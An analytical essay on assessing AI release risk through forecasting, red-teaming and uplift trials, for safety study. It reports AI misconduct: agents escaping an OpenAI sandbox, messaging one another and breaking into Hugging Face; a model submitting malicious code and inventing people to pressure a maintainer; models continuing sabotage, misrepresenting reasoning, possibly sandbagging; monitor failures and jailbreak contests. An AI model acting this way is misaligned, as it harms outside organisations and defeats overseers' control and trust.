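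The forecasters could be security experts or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. For AI risks, few experts know both AI and the other relevant field, such as virology. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests superforecasters as a partial substitute. But it describes as an open question whether they can usefully estimate how much a model's abilities would help with one step of a cyberattack.

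Each forecaster writes down an estimate alone, so that the most senior person doesn't sway the others. Say five of them answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40%. They then read one another's reasons, without names attached, and answer again. This is roughly the Delphi method, which dates from the Cold War. The forecaster who said 40% had watched the red team hijack the agent in an afternoon, and the one who said 5% knew that only 2,000 customers would get it in the first month. The new answers are 10%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 30%, and the company takes the median, 20%, because a single extreme answer hardly moves it. The company should also keep the first answers. People who talk to each other tend to converge whether or not they are getting closer to the truth, and the company can only find out whether the second round was more accurate by scoring both.

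Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast that the emails will leak scores 0.64 if they do and 0.04 if they don't. Someone who forecasts 50% for everything always scores 0.25.

The square is there to reward honesty. If a forecaster really believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the score they should expect is

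*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

and its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*). This is zero only when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by announcing what they believe. With enough questions, the company can also check their calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and what then happens. About a fifth of the events to which they gave 20% should have occurred.

### Launching now, later or with a safeguard

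A developer deciding on a release wants to know what would happen under each of its options. It can ask for a conditional forecast, the probability of an event if something else happens first. Suppose the medians for the leak are:

| If the company... | Chance of a leak within 90 days of launch |
|---|---|
| launches now | 20% |
| launches in two months, after more testing | 12% |
| launches now, but the agent must ask before writing to a new address | 5% |

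The safeguard looks better than the delay, and the company can weigh the 15-point reduction against the irritation of customers who have to approve messages. If it launches with the safeguard and nothing leaks, the 5% forecast scores 0.05² = 0.0025. The other two forecasts can't be scored, because nobody will know what would have happened under those options. This is a serious weakness, because a forecast that persuades a company to avoid an option can then never be checked.

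Conditional forecasts have a subtler problem, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates with elections. A conditional forecast shows what tends to go together, while a decision-maker wants to know what causes what. Suppose companies add the approval step only when their red team has broken the agent badly. Of 30 past launches, ten had the step and three of those leaked, while the other 20 did not have it and two of those leaked. A good forecaster who hears that the next launch will have the step should give it a 30% chance of leaking, compared with 10% for a launch without it, even if the step has halved the risk every time. A decision-maker therefore has to ask what would happen if the company added the step to *this* agent, given what its red team has already found.

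Alexander reports that forecasters might get closer to a causal answer by combining many conditional forecasts, one for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would require 1,024 forecasts, more than any human panel would agree to make, though an AI might produce them. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. A company can do nearly as well by giving the approval step to half its first customers, chosen at random, and scoring the forecasts for both halves.

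### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked

OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up the race between AI companies and lower their safety standards, so it used conditional forecasts to study what it called "acceleration risk". According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it recruited forecasters with strong records in competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would launching with less publicity than GPT-3 had received.

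OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it launched GPT-4 without the further delay. It said that recent launches had shown the limits of keeping quiet, particularly when a model could do something new that anyone could try. The forecasters may have been right, but we can't tell. The report gives the direction of their predictions but no probabilities, so a reader doesn't know whether six more months would have made a large or trivial difference. OpenAI described the approach as experimental.

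In late 2023, Google DeepMind asked superforecasters to predict when leading models would reach certain "critical capability levels", at which the company thinks a model could do severe harm without extra protection. The forecasters predicted 2025 or 2027 for some of these levels, according to *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024), a talk by one of the company's researchers.

A developer can use dates like these to judge how long it has to prepare. Phuong said that DeepMind's tests were still too easy to show whether a model had reached a critical level. Scores on most of them had risen by about 20% between two Gemini models released two or three months apart, and a few weeks of effort to get more out of the models added roughly another 30%. Her team was also working on a way to forecast a capability without asking anyone's opinion. When a model fails a task, the testers measure how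 much help it would have needed. If a person has to pick the best of eight suggestions at one step, that counts as three bits of help, since 2³ = 8. A drop from 40 bits last year to 15 now shows clear progress, even if the model failed the task both times.

Neither company seems to have made panel forecasts of harm a regular part of its releases. OpenAI does publish forecasts with its new models, but they are the statistical predictions of misbehaviour described earlier. Most published forecasts of harm come from outside the industry and concern AI in general, so a developer can't learn much from them about the model it is deciding whether to release.

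### A virology test passed years early

The most relevant of these outside studies concerns biological weapons. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI. The median expert's answers are below, and the generalists gave similar answers about AI's abilities.

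| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and on the sale of DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protection against jailbreaks, a requirement to keep leading models proprietary, and a law making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated that together these would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But they were asked to assume that the safeguards were in place, and protection against jailbreaks is hard to build.

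Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI had probably also gained a second listed ability, answering long questions about biological threats.

Once the condition had come true, anyone who accepted the 1.5% forecast should have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% to something near 1.5%. Yet when the institute later asked a different panel a similar question, the median was 0.3% again, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. Perhaps the second panel just disagreed with the first. Or perhaps the first panel, asked to imagine an AI that could pass the test by early 2026, imagined one that was also much more capable in every other way. o3 did well on the test without those other capabilities. If so, the first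 panel gave a reasonable forecast for the AI they imagined, but it would have misled a developer who used it as a warning.

### Novices in a laboratory

The second panel's forecasts were easier to check because they were about the result of a trial. The non-profit Active Site was testing whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work, and the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what the trial would find.

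*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt, without being taught how, tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI, while the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus.

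| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, the median forecaster expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to succeed, but only four did. The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard it is to keep cells alive the first time, but there were only 17 of them, so this could also be chance.

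The forecasters certainly overestimated how many novices would succeed. They probably also overestimated how much AI would help, but they were less wrong about that. Their median forecasts imply that AI would roughly double the success rate. So few people finished that the trial can't rule this out, with a 95% interval for the ratio between the groups of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also found signs that AI helped people make partial progress, since more people with AI than without it reached 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

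Tests on a computer would have misled the forecasters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI got about 17% of answers right on biology questions and coding tasks, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet. In the lab, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

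Together, the two studies suggest that people expected AI to pass tests later than it did, but assumed too readily that passing them would make it useful. In METR's trial with programmers, experts also overestimated how much AI would help. An estimate of harm requires predicting both what AI will be able to do by a given date and what effect that ability will have. Errors in these two predictions may partly cancel if they run in opposite directions, but I wouldn't call the resulting estimate well calibrated.

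Learning the result changed the panel's views only a little. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate of an outbreak then rose to 0.7%. The panel evidently thought that laboratory skill matters but that a novice would face many other obstacles to causing an epidemic. For an actual repeat in 2026, they expected a success rate of 7% with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. These forecasts concern much better models than the ones in the trial, and they could easily be too low given how the virology test turned out.

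### Forecasts from AI

Alexander says a superforecaster panel costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which is too short for such a panel. AI forecasters are much faster, and by the end of 2026 they are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

The forecasting website Metaculus has been comparing bots with professional forecasters since 2024. The bots are programs that use language models to research a question and give a probability. A team of the ten best bots competes against a team of ten professionals. The score on a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so they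 typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the score was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the summer score was −0.26, or about 0.3% less probability.

A gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Still, four of the ten individual professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

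In July, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute had last collected superforecasts for it in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market's current price. A pseudonymous critic calculated in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) that 442 of the 527 entrants had done worse than if they had copied that price, and that none had reliably done better. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either, so the problem isn't specific to AI. It still matters when forecasting what a new model will do, because there is usually no market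 on that question and so no price to rely on.

A developer could now cheaply get forecasts for every release on short-term questions about ordinary events. Before each launch, it could ask several AI forecasters and a few people hundreds of these questions, such as whether someone will publish a working jailbreak within a week, or whether the company will have to restrict the email agent within three months. By the next launch, it would know how most of them turned out. I see little excuse for not doing this.

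A developer choosing between a delay and a safeguard would be relying on answers to conditional questions. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute is nevertheless using AI to forecast catastrophes. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard, updated weekly, that shows the median forecast of four leading models. In September, the median chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The institute's regular panel of human experts had given 0.3% and 2% on a similar question a few months earlier. The models also predicted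 how capable the best AI would be in six months. The estimate for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high when each model assumed a result at the high end of its own prediction.

These figures are hard to interpret. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and nobody can score them for decades. All four models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they were estimating the danger of products like themselves. A developer could avoid the most serious form of this problem by never using a candidate model, or its close relatives, to forecast the harm from its own release. It should also be wary of treating agreement among four models as four independent opinions, because models trained on much the same text are likely to make the same mistakes.

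### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

Forecasters improve by making many predictions and checking the results, but they can't practise this way on epidemics caused by AI. Suppose one expert says the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.3% and another says 1.5%. If 2028 passes without one, that favours the first expert by a factor of 0.997/0.985, or about 1.01. It would take about 190 such years to favour the first expert tenfold.

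The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gives a rare disaster the right probability from one who calls it impossible. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening on each occasion, a forecaster who always says 1% can expect an average score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% can expect 0.0100 (lower is better). A logarithmic score, like the one Metaculus uses, is better because the penalty for saying 0% is unlimited if the disaster happens, but that penalty applies only after the disaster.

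The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the institute set up its 2022 tournament partly to look for a link between accuracy on small questions and accuracy on large ones. Results from the laboratory survey weakly suggest that accuracy on small questions may do little to settle the large ones. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial put the risk of a large outbreak at 0.18%, not far from the whole panel's 0.3%. The middle half of the whole panel's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. A developer who sees only the median would not know how much the forecasters disagreed.

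Forecasting from past trends also works unusually badly for AI. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Repeated misses in the same direction are hard to explain as luck, though a single one proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. *Declare and Justify* (2024) adds that there may not be many generations of models left before one is dangerous, which would leave forecasters little time to build a track record and correct their methods.

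A developer can give forecasters more practice by splitting the catastrophe into steps and asking about each. It might ask how likely someone is to jailbreak the model within a month, how much more often a novice would then succeed in the laboratory, how many people would try, and how likely they would be to get the DNA despite screening. Researchers can check at least the first two answers, and a panel that got them wrong will know to adjust. The final number can still be far off because the estimates are multiplied together. If each of the four is double the true value, the result is 16 times the true value, and forecasters who overrate a model's abilities in one answer will tend to do so in the others.

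## What testing before release has found and missed

Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. A red team is harder to score because the harm it prevents can't be counted. If the pharmacy chain's testers notice that the assistant confuses pounds with kilograms, and the chain fixes this, nobody can say how many overdoses parents would otherwise have reported.

### What a fair count would need

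Suppose the chain's red team finds 30 kinds of failure before launch, and customers report ten more in the first year. The team found 75% of the known kinds, but probably a smaller share of all kinds, because customers report only what they notice, and few parents would notice a slightly wrong dose. The percentage also ignores severity. The team would have done badly if 28 of its 30 findings were rude jokes and the customers' ten included an overdose.

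The chain would also have to estimate what would have happened without the exercise. A pharmacist who briefly tried the assistant might have found half of the 30 anyway, and some of the others might never have come up in real use. The team deserves credit only for the rest. It also shouldn't be blamed for a failure that the chain introduced with an update three months after launch.

The chain could get a better figure by planting 20 failures in a test copy and counting how many the team finds, though the result would hold only for failures like the planted ones. It could also bring in a second team that hasn't seen the first team's results. If the first team finds 30 failures and the second finds 20, with 12 on both lists, the second team has found 40% of the first team's failures. Its 20 are therefore probably about 40% of the total, which suggests 50 failures in all. Together the teams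 have found 38, so about 12 remain. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. With failures, the estimate tends to be too low because both teams easily find the obvious ones.

Published accounts of AI releases show that testing finds some real failures and misses others, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Companies choose which failures to describe, some count successful attempts while others count kinds of failure, and nobody knows how many failures are still undiscovered. Some cases are also hard to classify. OpenAI's simulation revealed calculator hacking, but the company ran it after the release, and some testers said that the flattering version of GPT-4o felt off.

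### Public contests

In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas attacked chatbots from eight companies. Each person had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 challenges. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the contest, counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations. That is about eight conversations per person, or six to seven minutes per conversation if everyone took part once.

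The contest showed that outsiders with no special access could quickly make leading models break their rules. It is weaker evidence about testing before release, because many of the models were already on the market and an hour of testing would miss failures that take days to find.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a smaller exercise in October 2024, at a computer security conference in Virginia. In two days, teams found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. They also found that some categories in NIST's list of AI risks were too vague to use. NIST wrote a report but did not publish it. WIRED revealed this in August 2025, citing people who said officials had feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how serious the 139 findings were or whether anyone fixed them.

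A much larger contest in spring 2025 tested AI agents, which can act as well as talk. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Contestants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, trying, for instance, to get them to leak data or make forbidden payments. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded.

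If each attempt independently has a 1 in 30 chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. When Zou and colleagues turned successful attacks into a fixed test, nearly all the agents similarly broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Bigger and more capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks.

Attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others. This partly helps developers, since one repair may stop thousands of attacks, but it also lets attackers practise on another developer's model.

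### Invited testers and the wider public

Two groups of people tested the same kind of safeguard for Anthropic, with different results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguard, a set of filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Both groups looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets the model to answer every question on a list of forbidden questions.

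| | Invited round | Public round |
|---|---|---|
| Active testers | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated time spent | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Testers who got all of them answered | 0 | 4 |
| Clear universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The two rounds aren't directly comparable. Anthropic changed the filters between them because the first version refused too many harmless questions, and the new version may have been easier to bypass. But the larger group could explain the difference by itself. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 has about a 58% chance of including no one who can.

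A company that stopped after the invited round could have correctly reported 3,000 hours of failed attacks, but that total would have been little evidence that the group included anyone able to succeed. Success at this sort of attack seems to depend on a few unusually good attackers, so a developer gains more from widening the pool than from asking the same people to continue.

### What government testers found

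AISI's staff are skilled, and companies give them unusual access. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the effort required had grown. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours to find one in a model released six months later.

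Those times are more useful than the fact that both models eventually failed. If every system breaks, a pass or fail result can't distinguish a model that would delay an expert for a day from one that a novice could break in a few hours. The time also depends on the attacker's skill, so a comparison between models needs testers of about the same skill.

AISI also tests whether models would undermine safety research if a company put them to work on it. In a test of recent Claude models, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6 and was significantly more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share these faults. AISI tried a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models had recognised the test. When a model performs poorly, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks an ability or is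 underperforming on purpose.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, two safety tests caused incidents. OpenAI gave its account of the more damaging one in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, on several models. One was an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to contain them. In July, agents running mainly on the research model got out of the sandbox and onto the internet. While looking for the answers to their tasks, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private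 data.

Several of OpenAI's precautions failed:

| What OpenAI relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| A sandbox that it had tested and validated | Agents combined previously unknown flaws in a service inside the sandbox |
| Keeping agents on separate tasks apart | Agents had been leaving one another messages since May |
| Monitors that read models' reasoning | OpenAI used them on most internal coding work, but not on these tests |
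| Staff who would stop a dangerous test | Staff saw several warning signs and let testing continue or resume |

The choice of tasks also contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that were stuck and had no good way to give up seem to have caused most of the trouble.

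OpenAI's staff had already seen parts of the problem. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this alert.

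The agents then overloaded an internal service, which crashed on 4 July. The security team closed the routes it knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

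OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made that judgment knowing what to look for, and a monitor that recognises a past attack may do worse on the next one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

The incident is hard to classify as a find or a miss. OpenAI ran the test to learn what its models could do, and it learned that they could attack a real company and would do so without instructions. But its earlier testing of the sandbox plainly missed something serious. Customers faced less danger than the incident might suggest. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks by a factor of more than 100.

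### A test that reached a real software project

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its incident, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given seven models a simulated network to break into, in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations.

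| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on somebody being careful.

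Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, but those runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 44 clean runs from the other five models don't show that those models wouldn't overstep, since they come to only about nine runs per model. A model that overstepped 21% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of nine clean runs.

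AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did in hacking tests, so no agent broke out of its sandbox. It had also turned off the developers' filters and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.

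AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, recreated the exercise with simulated targets to test whether Mythos 5 could be defended on the grounds that it thought the people were part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

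AISI (2026) reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less common. Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much they had improved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that can conclude that a real person is fictional is dangerous whether or not the conclusion is sincere. Anthropic's own analysis of the runs, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

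### Misses that came to light later

Anthropic's tests had gone wrong as well. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission. The company missed a batch of records in that search and came across them in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

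Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

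The number of known misses rose from zero to three, then to four, because Anthropic searched more thoroughly. A company that never searches its old records can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents. The last search is reassuring because it was so broad, but it relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude.

Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's latest assessment of its models, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. The company then raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Testing before a release can't replace regular checks that the safeguards still work.

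### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues made the charge of "security theater" because they worry that the word "red-teaming" reassures people regardless of what the testers did. A company that hired experts for months and one that ran a list of prompts overnight can both say that they red-teamed their models.

The better exercises seem to be real attempts to find failures. Anthropic and Gray Swan offered strangers money to break their targets, and the strangers succeeded. AISI reports failures in every system it tests, which no company would want from an exercise done for show. An exercise is for show when no result could embarrass anyone. One example comes from a Chinese online shop, where an engineer said the company aimed only to be the second-worst in its industry.

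The criticism is stronger when applied to the conclusions people draw from tests that find no problems. OpenAI's validation of its sandbox and the work of Anthropic's 183 invited testers were presumably sincere, but both could have given false assurance. A developer can guard against this by stating beforehand who will attack the system, for how long, with what access, and what would count as failure. Readers could then see whether the test was hard to pass. If the developer writes the description afterwards, it can leave out whatever didn't go well.

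### Harmful text and the ability to do harm

Another objection is that red-teaming measures the wrong thing. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that an exercise usually ends when the model produces something harmful, without anyone checking whether a person could use it or could have found the same information with a search engine. A red team might report that a model had described how to make a poison even if the description was wrong or already in a library book.

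Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to measure uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives someone beyond the tools they already have. They propose at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their main measure is the ratio

*U* = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI).

A *U* of 1 means the model adds nothing. Comparing people who use the model with the model alone shows whether they contribute anything or only pass on its answer.

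Standard statistical practice is designed mainly to avoid false alarms, but in safety testing, missing a real danger is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would matter, such as *U* = 5, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. A study that finds no significant uplift should also show that the true effect lies within a safe range, because a nonsignificant result alone doesn't establish this.

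The laboratory trial with 153 novices comes close to what they ask for. Its results give a *U* of 0.79 for completing all the core tasks. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, but it does rule out a fivefold increase, at least for those tasks and mid-2025 models. It had no AI-only condition, which would have made little sense because a chatbot can't do physical laboratory work.

The ratio can also mislead. An increase from one success in a million to five in a million gives a *U* of 5, while an increase from 20% to 60% gives a *U* of only 3, even though it is far more dangerous. If nobody succeeds without AI, a single lucky success with it makes *U* infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but a developer would want to see the raw numbers before deciding.

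Time is a bigger difficulty, because the novices spent eight weeks in the laboratory and a developer can't repeat that for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running a new trial when the prediction is worrying. This looks hard so far, because AI's results on written and computer tests were a poor guide to how much it helped novices in the laboratory. Fitting the formula would also require many trials, and few exist.

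Even without an uplift trial, developers need to know about a jailbreak because it shows that a safeguard has failed. The information it releases may be useless today, but if the next model has more knowledge and the same filter, the same jailbreak could release usable information.

The objection also applies only to misuse, and mainly to dangerous knowledge. When an agent leaks a customer's emails or invents people to deceive a programmer, the action itself is the harm, so there is no need to compare the agent with a search engine. Uplift trials are therefore mostly suited to testing weapons-related knowledge. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves regard red-teaming as an important but incomplete check.

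### METR's reviews of Anthropic's conclusions

A company's overall judgment of risk can be wrong even if the individual tests behind it are sound. METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's judgments, agreed in March 2026 that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. But in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR adds that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Some of the best evidence therefore didn't exist when Anthropic released the model.

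Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It acknowledged that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

METR's staff reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than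 outsiders would suppose.

This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

In November, METR reviewed for a second time how far Anthropic's models could automate AI research, with much more access than before. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

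Both reviews accept Anthropic's conclusion, but the October review does so for a reason that won't hold as models become more capable. Developers will no longer be able to argue that their models couldn't cause a catastrophe, and will have to show that the models wouldn't, or that safeguards would stop them. Jurkovic and colleagues didn't think Anthropic's evidence was good enough to show either.

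## How findings change the decision to release

Testers rarely decide whether a company releases a model. They report to managers, who also hear from the people who built the model and the people who will sell it. The managers' decision depends largely on which findings the company has agreed to treat as reasons to stop a release, and on whether anyone outside the launch team has the power to block it.

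### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT in spring 2025. A candidate model went through automated tests of its abilities and personality, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but mainly to track its progress. Managers therefore had a much stronger reason to listen to a tester who got the model to help with a weapon than to one who caught it lying.

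A blocking test needs a threshold and a rule for who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the pharmacy chain decides that its assistant may get at most 1% of difficult dosing questions wrong. It asks 200 questions and finds two errors, a rate of 1% with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. That interval is too wide to show whether the assistant breaks the limit, so the chain launches if the testers have to prove that it does and waits if the builders have to prove that it doesn't. To prove that, the builders would need about 300 questions without an error.

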